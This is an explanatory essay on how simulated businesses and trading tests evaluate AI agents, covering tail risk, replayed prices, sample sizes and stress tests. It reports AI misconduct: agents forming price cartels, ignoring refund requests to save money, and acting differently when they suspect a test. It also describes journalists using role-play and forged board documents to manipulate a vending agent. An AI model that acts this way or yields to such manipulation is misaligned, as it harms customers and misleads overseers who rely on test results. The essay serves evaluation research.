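In November 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put a similar machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom for three weeks. Joanna Stern wrote the newspaper's account, which To Vima republished.

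The agent kept to its rules while only a handful of people could message it. Then the newspaper opened the chat to nearly 70 journalists. One of them persuaded the agent, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a day of free goods. A colleague then told it to stop charging, citing an invented company rule, and it cut every price to zero. It also bought and gave away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and by then it was more than $1,000 in debt.

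The second version used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added a chief executive agent to supervise the shopkeeper. At first it refused to lower prices. Then a journalist produced a forged company charter and minutes of a fictitious board meeting, at which the board had supposedly suspended the chief executive's powers and all profit-making sales. The two agents discussed the decision and accepted it, and everything was free again.

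Anthropic and Andon Labs suggest the agent lost track of its goals because its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, had filled up. Anthropic also says this version of Claude had fewer safeguards than the models it sells, so the trial probably overstates how easily an ordinary Claude model would have given in.

The number of people who try to trick the agent matters too. Suppose each person has a 2% chance of success. If five people try once each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%. With 70 people, it is 1 − 0.98^70, or 76%. One success is enough to make everything free for everybody. A simulator that tests each customer separately would show that the agent resists 98% of attempts, and might give it a good score.

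These customers were acting rationally, since they enjoyed themselves and got free snacks. Few strangers would write 140 messages to a vending machine for a snack, but an agent in charge of larger sums would give people a stronger reason to try.

Few of the events in these shops and start-ups have a counterpart in the published rules of EnterpriseArena, CEO-Bench, Vending-Bench 2 or Business Arena:

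| Event in a real trial | Closest match in the four simulators |
| --- | --- |
| Almost nobody visits the business | CEO-Bench and Vending-Bench 2 supply potential customers by formula |
| Customers work together to get free goods | Single customers in Vending-Bench 2 demand refunds |
| A customer forges documents to change who is in charge | Suppliers in Vending-Bench 2 deceive the agent about prices and terms |
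| A customer proposes an illegal contract | Business Arena fines agents that sell without a permit |
| Customers get bored with tricking the agent | None |
| Someone reports thefts from the shelf | None |
| An email provider blocks the agent's account | None |

A designer could add any of these now, but is much less likely to have thought of a forged board resolution beforehand, which is the best argument for real trials. A single trial can prove that an event is possible, but gives hardly any idea of how often to expect it. The newsroom trial had two successful takeovers in three weeks, but the organisers had practically invited people to attempt them, so nobody can use that rate to estimate the monthly probability of a takeover at a shop in a railway station.

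### Replaying recorded prices

Trading agents are easier to test on real data because researchers can use real prices without risking money. In historical replay, a program releases recorded prices and news one day at a time. The agent places its orders using only the information available that morning. The program then fills them at the recorded price and updates the portfolio.

*StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replayed 82 trading days from March to June 2025. Each of 13 models started with $100,000 and could trade the shares of 20 large US companies once a day. The paper compared them with a strategy that split the money equally among the 20 stocks on the first day and made no further trades.

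According to the paper's abstract, most models struggled to beat this passive strategy, but in the main results eight of the 13 did, with returns of 1.1% to 2.5% against 0.4%. All 13 also had a smaller maximum drawdown (the largest fall from an earlier peak), at 11.2% to 14.9% against 15.2%. Reducing the drawdown this much takes no great skill, because somebody who kept a quarter of the money in cash and put the rest into the passive strategy would have had a drawdown of about 11.4%.

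The researchers then compared a period of falling prices, January to April 2025, with one of rising prices, May to August. The rankings changed a lot, with GPT-OSS-120B going from last place to first, though Kimi-K2 stayed fairly steady. Every agent did worse than the passive strategy when prices fell and better when they rose. This is a bad sign for how the agents would perform in a crisis. Keeping some cash should have made them lose less than a fully invested portfolio, so their timing or choice of shares must have cost them money.

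GPT-OSS-120B's rise may be partly due to chance. It was the most erratic model, and its average return for what seems to be the same set-up is −0.9%, −0.4% and −1.2% in three different tables. The choice of shares also had a large effect. Kimi-K2 lost 4.6% when it could trade five companies and gained 3.2% when it could trade ten.

Chen, Yao and colleagues chose large, well-known companies partly so that no agent would happen to pick a share "driven by irrational market sentiment". This makes the scores steadier but removes some of the behaviour that a test of extreme events needs. They acknowledge that a four-month window can miss rare but important events, and that their replay ignores trading costs and limits on how much an agent can buy or sell.

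### When the model remembers the crash

Replaying past prices is not a useful test if the agent already knows what happened next. StockBench reports that GPT-5, asked about Apple's share price in 2021 without web search, described the trend correctly. The benchmark therefore uses only prices from after the models' training data ends, and the plan is to keep moving the test period forward.

This solution excludes the periods that would be most useful, such as the 2008 financial crisis and March 2020, because any recent model has probably been trained on many accounts of them. If an agent sells its shares in a replay of February 2020, we can't tell from its score whether it used good judgement or remembered the crash. Newer periods also become unusable as later models are trained on them. The spring of 2025 was new to the models in StockBench, but it may well be in the training data of models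 released in late 2026.

Simulated companies that use real history have the same problem. EnterpriseArena appears to replay the American economy from 2015 to 2025, so an agent might recognise the years from the interest rates and raise cash before the pandemic.

### Trading on live prices

Live trading avoids this problem because nobody knows tomorrow's prices. Fan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Trader*, let six models trade American and Chinese shares from 1 October to 7 November 2025, and ten cryptocurrencies from 1 to 14 November. They write of "real economic consequences", but their tools refer to a "simulated time", which suggests that the portfolios existed only on paper. The agents had to find their own news. Their returns were:

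| Model | US shares | Chinese shares | Cryptocurrencies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax-M2 | 9.6% | 1.3% | −14.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8.4% | −1.2% | −12.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.1% | 0.8% | −15.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.6% | −3.5% | −16.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.4% | −3.9% | −16.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.1% | −1.5% | −18.6% |
| Market index or index fund | 1.9% | 1.7% | −14.3% |

The models in *AI-Trader* ranked in almost the same order when trading rising US shares as when trading falling cryptocurrencies, with only the top two swapping places. If the two rankings were unrelated, so close a match would occur less than 1% of the time. *AI-Trader* stresses how poorly success in one market carried over to another, but that is true of the returns, not the ranking. The stable ranking contrasts with the reversal in StockBench. Neither study settles whether rankings hold as markets change, since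 each compares only a few short periods and the models in *AI-Trader* appear to have had just one attempt at each market.

Fan and colleagues also describe how one agent, DeepSeek-V3.1, handled a sudden shock. On 10 October, after President Trump threatened large tariffs on Chinese goods, the Nasdaq index fell by more than 3%, its biggest daily drop since April. The agent found the news and cut its technology shares from about 99% of the portfolio to 70%. The researchers say it effectively avoided the crash. However, its maximum drawdown in US shares over the whole period was 8.6%, more than twice the index fund's, so it was not a cautious investor overall. Two weeks later it relied on a single news article, bought defensive Chinese shares and missed most of a rally.

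Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *When Agents Trade*, ran a two-month live test called Agent Market Arena, with two stocks and two cryptocurrencies. They tried four agent designs, such as a single trader with a memory or a team of analysts with a risk manager, and ran each with several language models. They conclude that the design matters more than the model. But the model can also matter a great deal. With the single-trader design, returns on Tesla shares were 10.6% with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 40.8% with GPT-4.1, compared with 46.9% from simply holding the shares.

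The best model also depended on the asset. With the same design, GPT-4.1 gained 3.8% on shares of the drug company BioMarin while their price fell 6.9%, but on Bitcoin it did worse than GPT-4o and Gemini. All the models in these trading studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the returns are a poor guide to what current models would earn.

### Real tails, but very few extreme days

Real prices have fat tails without a designer having to add them, but a short test rarely includes an extreme move. If daily returns follow the Student's t curve used earlier, the chance of at least one five-standard-deviation fall is about 12% in StockBench's 82 trading days and 4% in *AI-Trader*'s 28-day test on US shares.

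The shocks that occurred were moderate. The Nasdaq's fall on 10 October was about three standard deviations, judging by the index fund's volatility in those weeks. The cryptocurrency index lost 14.3% in two weeks, but it was so volatile that this was only about 1.3 standard deviations for a period of that length.

StockBench's test period includes the market turmoil of April 2025, when the United States announced new tariffs. All 39 runs, three for each of 13 models, went through it, but they are evidence about only one crisis, which began with a political announcement and was followed by a recovery within weeks. An agent that bought as prices fell would look skilled in April 2025 but could be ruined in a crisis like 2008, when prices kept falling for months.

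The agent's trades don't affect prices in these tests either. Qian and colleagues calculate an agent's return for day t as:

r(t) = w(t) × (P(t) − P(t−1)) / P(t−1)

Here P is the market price, and w is 1 if the agent buys, −1 if it sells and 0 if it holds. The formula is accurate for someone with $100,000 in Apple shares, but would be wrong for a fund that has to sell billions of dollars' worth of shares in an afternoon.

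## What a score shows when extreme events are missing

Whether it matters that a simulator leaves out extreme events depends on what people want to conclude from the score. The same is true of a replay that ignores the agent's effect on prices.

### Coherence, ordinary uncertainty and real money

The most modest conclusion from a good score is that the agent stays coherent over a long task. It remembers its orders, keeps its records straight and still works sensibly after thousands of steps. Testing this requires a long run with many connected decisions, but it doesn't require realistic crises. Backlund and Petersson found that every model they tested had some runs that derailed because the model misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck on something irrelevant.

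A score can support the stronger conclusion that an agent manages ordinary uncertainty, such as slow months and late deliveries, only if the simulator gets common variation right, including how often bad months follow one another. The far tail hardly matters for this conclusion, because Gaussian noise and the fat-tailed Student's t distribution produce falls of two standard deviations about equally often.

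The boldest conclusion to draw from a score is that it is safe to give the agent real money. Extreme events matter most here, because an agent can lose more in one month than it earned in years of good management. But someone who gives an agent $500 and no power to borrow or sign contracts can't lose much more than $500, however extreme the event.

Even the modest conclusion requires construct validity, meaning that a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Andon Labs describes Vending-Bench 2 as measuring whether models "stay coherent and successfully manage a simulated business". Coherence and business skill are separate abilities, and the final bank balance combines them. In a 2026 talk, Petersson reported that Claude Opus 4.8 earned less than Opus 4.7. He linked the drop to Anthropic removing training that was meant to develop business skills. If he is right, a model can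 fall in the ranking without becoming less coherent.

### A ranking that reverses

Suppose two agents each run a company for 132 months, the length of a run in EnterpriseArena. Each month brings one random shock. Agent A keeps thin reserves and survives falls of up to 4 standard deviations. Agent B survives falls of up to 10. Because A has more of its money at work, it earns 10% more, so it scores 1.10 if it survives the whole run and B scores 1.00. Bankruptcy scores zero. The expected score is:

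score after survival × (1 − p)^132

Here p is the chance that a month brings a shock the agent can't survive.

With Gaussian noise, p is about 0.00003 for A. A's chance of bankruptcy over the whole run is 0.4%, and its expected score still rounds to 1.10. B practically never fails and scores 1.00, so A ranks higher.

If the noise instead follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, p rises to 0.0031 for A, which then goes bankrupt in 33% of runs, and its expected score drops to 0.73. B goes bankrupt in 2.7% of runs and has an expected score of 0.97. A would have to earn 46% more than B, instead of 10%, to match B's expected score.

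The ranking depends on how fat the tail is. Student's t gets closer to the normal distribution as its degrees of freedom increase:

| Monthly shocks, same standard deviation | A goes bankrupt | A's expected score | B's expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 0.4% | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Student's t, 10 degrees of freedom | 7.6% | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom | 21% | 0.87 | 1.00 |
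| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 33% | 0.73 | 0.97 |

The length of the run also matters, because even with the fattest of these tails, A has the higher expected score in any run of up to 33 months.

### Why mild simulators reward thin reserves

A developer who tests many agents in a simulator with Gaussian noise and keeps the highest scorer will tend to choose one like A. Training on the scores has the same effect because it strengthens whatever behaviour scores highest.

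In the example, B's reserves cover shocks six standard deviations larger than A's do, and holding them lowers the score by 0.10 points. If each standard deviation of protection lowers the score by the same amount, the reserve with the highest expected score covers about 4 standard deviations with Gaussian noise and about 8.5 with the fattest tail in the table. An agent trained on Gaussian noise would therefore learn to hold about half the reserves it needs for that tail.

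EnterpriseArena is an exception, because its scoring formula rewards large cash reserves even when shocks are mild.

The same problem affects legal risks. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) mentions that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games in Vending-Bench Arena, the version with competing agents. Real companies risk large fines for this. In the simulation, agents could report misconduct to management, but every report received the same automated reply and led to no action, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). The score therefore includes any profit from a cartel but not the risk of a ruinous fine.

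### What three or five runs can show

Suppose an agent completes five runs without going bankrupt. If its true chance of bankruptcy is p per run, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^5. This is 5% when p is 45%, so at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 45%. The upper limit would be 63% after three runs without bankruptcy and 26% after ten.

If a failure happens in one run in 100, researchers need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. According to Andon Labs, one simulated year costs $104 in model fees for GPT-6 Sol and $810 for GPT-6 Astra, so 300 one-year runs would cost about $31,000 and $243,000, respectively.

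Small samples can also make an agent look worse than it is. GPT-5.4 went bankrupt in all five of its EnterpriseArena runs, but its true survival rate could still be as high as 45%. Qwen3.5-9B survived four of its five runs, and its true rate could be anywhere from 28% to 99%.

Average scores are similarly uncertain. In the September 2026 ranking from Andon Labs, Claude Opus 5 was $245 ahead of Opus 4.7, but the margins printed beside their scores were ±$2,094 and ±$1,181. The ranking doesn't define these margins, but the data can't show which model is better whether they are standard deviations or standard errors. Andon Labs has sometimes added runs for this reason. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 had started every price cartel in five competitive runs, and Andon Labs ran 24 more to support a slightly stronger statistical claim.

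More runs help much less if they all share a random seed. Suppose a designer uses the fattest tail in the table and gives A and B five runs each. With a new seed for every run, A gets the higher average only about one time in six. With one seed for all the runs, A faces the same shocks in each and either survives all five or fails all five, so it gets the higher average two times in three. Running 50 simulations with that seed would be no better than running five.

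The same problem lasts longer when the economic history is fixed. Another laboratory can easily choose a new seed, but everyone who uses EnterpriseArena as published tests agents on the same eleven years.

Reporting only an agent's best run can hide its failures. An agent that goes bankrupt in two thirds of its runs has a 70% chance of surviving at least one of three runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's $11.3 million in CEO-Bench came from the best of its three runs, and it went bankrupt in the other two.

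### The case for simple, mild simulators

Designers have good reasons to keep their simulators mild. Failure in a mild simulator is informative, because an agent that loses track of its cash in quiet months is unlikely to do better in a crisis. Only 16% of EnterpriseArena runs survived, and over half of the CEO-Bench runs ended in bankruptcy, although neither simulator contains anything like the 1987 crash. Adding such a crash would have revealed little more about the agents that had already failed.

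Simple rules also make it easier to find out why an agent failed. Backlund and Petersson checked whether agents broke down around the time their context windows filled. They found no clear connection, so a shortage of memory was probably not the cause. If the simulator had contained market crashes and customer panics, they would have had to rule those out too.

The strongest argument is that every realistic feature needs numbers that nobody has tested. In the table above, A has the higher expected score with ten degrees of freedom, but B does with five. A company's records are usually too short to show which value is right. A designer who chooses three degrees of freedom may therefore be choosing the winner, and readers may trust the result more because the simulator sounds more realistic.

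These arguments justify using mild simulators to test coherence and, if the simulators reproduce common variation accurately, the handling of ordinary uncertainty. They don't justify trusting the resulting scores for agents that will manage a lot of real money. Gaussian noise is also an assumption about the tail, and the evidence from markets and companies contradicts it. Showing results for several tails, as the table does, is more honest than choosing one.

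Success in a mild world is also much weaker evidence than failure. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be A or B, and an observer sees only whether it survives. With the fattest tail, B survives five runs 87% of the time and A only 13%, so an agent that survives all five is nearly 7 times as likely to be B as A. With Gaussian noise, B survives 300 runs practically every time and A 29% of the time, so an agent that survives all 300 is still only 3.5 times as likely to be B.

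Some failures in simulations without extreme events don't carry over to real companies either. EnterpriseArena ends a run after a single month of negative cash, but a real lender might get an emergency loan from its bank.

### Language models against 249 MBA students

A score is easier to interpret if people have taken the same test. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) used Back Bay Battery, a simulation that business schools use for teaching. The player manages a battery manufacturer for eight years and divides a limited research budget between an established technology, which initially brings in about 80% of revenue, and a new one. Large forecasting errors or repeated losses get the player fired.

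The researchers tested 34 language models and compared their results with the first attempts of 249 MBA students from five different years. Their score gives equal weight to total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new technology. They scaled it to the best and worst runs in the data, so a score of 0.6 would mean little on its own.

The best models were o3-mini, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which all beat the students' average. Several newer models scored below it, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made good profits but invested very little in the new technology. Ranking the models only against each other would have shown that these newer models did worse than older ones, but not that they did worse than trained people.

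Beating the students' average profit is a modest achievement, and Allen and McDonald present the human results only as context. The students were taking a course on disruptive technology, which probably led them to expect the new battery to succeed. They played outside class, and the researchers can't rule out that some later students used ChatGPT. Their profits averaged $62.1 million but varied widely. The published standard error implies a standard deviation of about $80 million.

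The study is also a useful test of construct validity. Among earlier models, those that scored higher on a set of difficult science questions also ran the battery company better, but among the latest models, those that scored higher ran it worse. Allen and McDonald conclude that strategy requires different abilities from science, and that the newest models handle strategic uncertainty badly.

This may go too far, because the simulation is deterministic. The old technology always enters a downturn around year 4, and early, sustained investment in the new one can be very profitable. A player who just likes new technology will therefore look far-sighted, while GPT-5's caution would have been right if the new battery had failed. The overall pattern was the same when players could not be fired, and telling models to focus on the new technology helped GPT-5 only slightly. These checks make it less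 likely that GPT-5 merely misunderstood the goal, but they don't show whether a high score reflects good judgement or a preference that happens to suit this simulation. The comparison with students also doesn't show how either group would handle extreme events, because both faced the same single downturn.

Human comparisons in the other benchmarks are weaker. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in Vending-Bench 2, around four times the best models' results, but this is not a measured score. In EnterpriseArena, the two finance professionals who beat every model may have already known how the simulated company would develop. Han and colleagues report that two experts with the same amounts of experience as these professionals checked the simulator's full financial trajectories, so the two pairs are probably the same people.

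### When the agent knows it is a test

All this assumes that an agent behaves the same way in a simulated company as in a real one, but some agents recognise the simulation. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) relays a report from Andon Labs that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 and remembered parts of the demand formula from the published paper. The model suspected a trap when a supplier went out of business, and it thought customers' complaints were test questions.

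Fable 5.2 placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices. It also bargained weakly and paid 40% more for the same goods. It came 12th with $9,628, while Gemini 4 Carbon earned $16,484. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to Fable 5.2's reluctance to take risks. The result is still an exception to the rule that failure in a mild world is informative, because an agent less suspicious of its surroundings might have done better.

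In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reacted differently. Andon Labs reports that it considered withholding a payment because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to get it to. Recognising a test can make an agent more timid or less scrupulous, and you can't tell which from the final balance.

The reports about Claude Opus 5 contain clearer evidence of misconduct than of the model recognizing that it was in a simulation. Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six competitive runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. TechRepublic says that in one run Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and carried no clear penalty. An agent could reason the same way about a real shop. TechRepublic links this conduct to Opus 5's record balance of $11,182, but that score comes from the version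 without competitors.

Other tests give evidence that Opus 5 sometimes acts on a suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic examined its models' internal states during behavioural audits, but cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, finds the company's wording confusing. On a plain reading, awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice in 32% of the transcripts for Opus 5 and 43% for the newer Mythos 5.2. cheema also points out that Anthropic says very little about how much this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction.

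In a small experiment for *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The researcher calls the work very tentative, and the comparison uses a single task, chosen because it had seemed the most revealing. Still, the size of Fable 5.2's drop suggests that good conduct in an obvious test is poor evidence of good conduct elsewhere.

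If an agent recognizes the simulator, its score could be especially misleading about how it handles extreme events. An agent that remembers the simulator's formulas may also know which events they leave out, and can then run down its reserves without danger. The same agent might be more careful with a real company, or it might have learned a habit of keeping too little in reserve.

Researchers have tried to disguise their simulators. Han and colleagues replaced calendar dates with labels such as "Jan 2xx0", but a model could still infer the years from the economic data. Allen and McDonald disguised the simulation Back Bay Battery by renaming it, its company, technologies and customer groups, and rewriting the introduction. When they asked six models how to win Back Bay Battery, four gave detailed answers that matched the public teaching materials. When they used the new name, none could give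 useful advice. But no model could have known an invented name, so the test doesn't show whether a model playing the disguised game would recognise its structure.

Petersson is experimenting with turning real situations into repeatable simulations, which should be harder to recognise as simulations. On one of Andon Labs' radio stations, a Gemini model had played a marching song of the Nazi-era German army at a listener's request. The company then replayed the request 25 times for each of several models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused. Replays provide a sample size that a live business can't, but only for incidents that have already happened.

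## Methods for stress-testing simulators and the agents in them

To see how an agent handles an incident that hasn't happened yet, a designer has to change the simulator. Some changes take a few lines of code, while others need a search program that runs the simulator thousands of times.

### Replacing the noise

The cheapest change is to replace Gaussian noise with draws that can be very large. A designer can use Student's t, or keep the normal distribution and add jumps, as the economist Robert Merton did for share prices in 1976. For a company's monthly margin, his jump-diffusion model would look like this:

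shock = s × z + J₁ + J₂ + … + J_N

Here z is a standard normal draw and s is the size of the ordinary noise. N, the number of jumps that month, follows a Poisson distribution and is usually zero. Each J is the size of one jump.

Suppose the ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 1, and a jump comes once in ten years on average, with its size drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 3. About two thirds of 132-month runs would then contain at least one jump, and a month at least ten ordinary standard deviations below normal would come about once a century. A jump is over within the month, so it is a good way to model a lawsuit or a warehouse fire, but a recession lasts longer and is better modelled as a regime.

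The shocks should also hit several parts of the company at once. A Student's t draw is a normal draw divided by a random number that occasionally comes close to zero. If all the indicators share that number in a given month, their extreme values tend to occur together. With three degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.5 between the normal draws, an extreme fall in one indicator comes with an equally rare fall in another about 31% of the time. With correlated Gaussian noise, this share shrinks towards zero as the falls get larger.

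The designer then checks whether the agents keep their ranking. This works best if every agent faces good and bad months in the same order under both distributions, so that only the size of the shocks changes. The designer can arrange this by converting each normal draw into the Student's t value with the same cumulative probability. A draw 1 standard deviation below the mean moves to 0.7 below it, and a draw 3 below moves to 5.3 below.

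Changing the noise in a simulator doesn't always change the result. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) simulated a share that hundreds of language-model agents hold and may all sell at once. With 400 agents, the price fell by 17.3% on average in the worst of their crashes. With three times as much Gaussian noise, the average fall was 17.2%, because the agents' selling caused it. Noise from any distribution has the same limitation, since it doesn't respond to what the agents do.

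### Changing one mechanism at a time

A designer can also weaken, strengthen or remove one part of the simulator and run the agents again. Chen and colleagues did this with the competitor in CEO-Bench. Under the standard rules, the competitor reacts by matching between 20% and 50% of the agent's gains in quality. They tried fixed rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, a competitor that makes only its preset moves, and no competitor. The task generally became easier as the competitor got weaker.

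The experiment used only Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it can't show whether a different competitor would change the ranking of models. Its baseline was that model's best run under the standard rules, which probably makes the competitor look less harmful than it is. Every variation also made the competitor's reaction weaker than the standard average of 35%. A stress test would make the reaction stronger, for example by having the competitor match 80% of the agent's gains.

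Pan and colleagues used the hand-written strategies described earlier to vary the behaviour of Business Arena's shopkeeper instead of the simulated world. A shopkeeper that took the shortcut of buying only the cheapest products ended with $80,433, compared with $144,069 for one that chose products by evidence of demand.

They conclude that competent behaviour consistently pays, but their results for supplier relationships fit this less well. A strategy that built up relationships carefully made $104,904, and one that ignored them made $105,382. A shopkeeper who chases discounts from unsuitable suppliers earns less ($88,462), but treating good suppliers well doesn't seem to increase earnings.

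The same tests could help a designer decide how severe to make a shock. Ignoring incidents in Business Arena costs only about 3% of final wealth, so the designer could make them worse until ignoring them costs, say, a third. But the method can only adjust mechanisms that already exist, so changing the settings of CEO-Bench's competitor, for example, won't produce a security breach.

### Writing a crisis into the run

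Banks have long tested themselves against written crises. *Assessing the Basel II Internal Ratings-Based Approach* (2014) describes the usual procedure:

1. Supervisors or the bank write an economic scenario, such as a deep recession.
2. Analysts translate it into a probability of default for each borrower.
3. A model calculates the losses on the bank's loans.
4. The analysts subtract the losses from the bank's provisions and capital to see whether it is still solvent.

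A simulated company can go through the same exercise, but the agent can respond during the crisis. In EnterpriseArena, a designer could set the chance of raising money to zero for 24 months. In Business Arena, unsold stock could fetch 30% of its cost instead of the guaranteed 85% whenever many sellers are short of cash. In Vending-Bench 2, all the suppliers of a product could fail in the same week.

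A funding drought would be a demanding test. In the failed EnterpriseArena run described earlier, GPT-5.4's cash fell from $40.3 million to $1.9 million in ten months, about $3.8 million a month. At that rate, a company would need about $92 million to survive two years without new funding. The two finance professionals had built up more than $150 million, which would have been enough.

The designer should vary the month in which a written crisis starts, because an agent or its developer will otherwise learn when to hoard cash. A written crisis also has no probability attached, so it shows what would happen in a two-year drought but not how much an agent should give up to prepare for one.

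Historical crises look more realistic, but language models may have memorised them. Wang and Saxena replayed a 2013 hoax in which hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report that an attack on the White House had injured Barack Obama. Gemini 3.5 Flash sold its shares in 28% of decisions, and most of its other replies mentioned the hack or called the report a hoax. When the researchers replaced Obama's name with "the President", the model sold in 96% of decisions. A designer who tested only the original wording would have overestimated the model's judgement. Changing names and dates is therefore a useful check on any historical scenario, though a model may still recognise the pattern of prices.

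### Trading agents in a simulated flash crash

Wang and Saxena also carried out the most detailed of these crisis tests. They began by rating 15 published designs for trading agents on four measures of robustness:

- foresight, meaning whether the agent watches for signs of a coming crash;
- reaction, meaning whether it can stop trading without waiting for a language model to think;
- containment, meaning whether it has firm limits on losses;
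- recovery, meaning whether it adapts after a crash.

No design earned full credit on any measure, and 39 of the 60 ratings were zero. The ratings are based on the papers' descriptions of each design, so they don't measure how well a running system would perform. They may also depend on who applies the checklist. A language model that did the same assessment, which also covered security, disagreed with the researchers on 53% of the ratings.

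TradingAgents, the most widely used of the designs, took more than 240 seconds per decision even in its fastest configuration. It would have had time for only a few decisions during the flash crash of May 2010, when US share prices fell by about 9% and recovered within an hour.

To test what effects slow decisions and missing limits could have, the researchers asked three language models to manage a holding of 300 shares in 108 situations, three times each. When an unsourced headline reported that the company was under investigation, GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time. They nearly always sold the whole holding.

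The researchers then gave these habits to hundreds of simulated agents trading a single share worth $100. Each agent decides once every 240 seconds. Other traders buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above. After ten minutes, one of three shocks arrives: the fake headline, a sale of 120,000 shares, or a faster sale of 220,000 shares that resembles the 2010 crash. The table gives the average of the largest fall in each run, with agents that behave like DeepSeek:

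| | Fake headline | Moderate sale | Crash like 2010 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| 400 agents, automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, both | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The automatic halt and the loss limit both run without input from the language model. The halt freezes new orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall, and the loss limit bars an agent from trading once it has lost 3%.

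Two other results would be hard to guess without a simulation. A loss limit that sells the agent's shares, as an ordinary stop-loss order does, made price falls much worse. The price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks, because each wave of sales pushed more agents past their limits. Faster agents also deepened the 2010-style crash, to 35.9% when they made decisions every 60 seconds.

Wang and Saxena repeated the experiment in 15 settings. The agents made the large crash worse in every one, and the halt and loss limit together brought it back to within about one percentage point of the level without agents. The fake headline's effect was less consistent. When agents decided at different intervals, between one and ten minutes, the headline crashed the market in only 13% of runs with 400 agents, but still did so in 97% of runs with 600.

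The simulated market favours halts because the share is worth $100 throughout and the price soon returns there. The researchers partly addressed this with a version in which the share's underlying value fell by 8%, and agents with both controls did better there too. But each simulation lasts only one hour, and an investor who stops trading and keeps the shares could still be ruined by a decline that lasts for months.

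### Simulated attackers and their stand-ins

Simulated participants who react to one another could produce crises that nobody scripted. The usual alternative, Monte Carlo simulation, draws shocks at random, so it can't produce a coordinated attack. *Stablecoin Design with Adversarial-Robust Multi-Agent Systems via Trust-Weighted Signal Aggregation* (You, Kuehlkamp and Joshi, 2026) uses interacting participants to test a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency meant to keep a fixed price. Simulated traders, liquidity providers and attackers put pressure on a program that manages the coin's reserves. The program gives less weight to participants whose behaviour looks manipulative.

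Over 1,200 scenarios with what the paper calls black-swan shocks, the new program reduced the largest deviation from the target price by 57% compared with an older design, and recovery was about three times as fast. (Elsewhere the paper gives 57% as the reduction in successful attacks, which is a different quantity.)

Language models played the participants only in a small demonstration. The large runs used cheaper stand-ins with scripted crisis behaviour, so these results can't show whether language-model participants find weaknesses that random shocks miss. The program detected 72% of attackers, but that rate depends on how the researchers wrote them. One of the black-swan shocks was a 10% fall in the value of the reserves, which is hardly extreme for cryptocurrencies. The index in *AI-Trader* lost 14.3% in two weeks without any special crisis.

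### Making rare events common and correcting for it

Sometimes a designer knows the distribution but can't afford to run the simulation long enough for a rare event to occur. Importance sampling makes the event common in the simulation, then gives each occurrence less weight to compensate.

Suppose the aim is to estimate the chance that a standard normal draw falls below −5. Only about one ordinary draw in 3.5 million does. The designer instead draws from N(−5, 1), a normal distribution centred on −5, so that about half the draws fall below −5. Each of those counts with a weight equal to the height of the original curve at z divided by the height of the new one:

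weight = exp(5z + 12.5)

Suppose the four draws are −4.3, −5.2, −4.6 and −5.9. The first and third are above −5, so they count as zero. The weight of −5.2 is exp(−13.5), or 0.00000137, and that of −5.9 is exp(−17), or 0.00000004. The average over all four is 0.00000035, and the true probability is 0.00000029. Four draws won't usually come this close, but 1,000 draws give a standard error of about 8% of the true probability. Ordinary sampling would need around 600 million draws for the same precision.

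For a 132-month run, the designer can pick one month at random and draw only that month's shock from N(−5, 1). Shifting every month would make the weights so uneven that one or two runs would decide the result. The weight of the whole run is:

weight = 132 / Σ exp(−5z_m − 12.5)

The sum covers all the months m, and z_m is the shock in month m. If the chosen month's shock is −5 and the others are ordinary, the run gets about 1/2,000 of the weight of an ordinary run. With 100 such runs, the designer could estimate a 1 in 26,000 chance of bankruptcy with a standard error of about a quarter of that value, provided that shocks below −5 are what bankrupt the agent.

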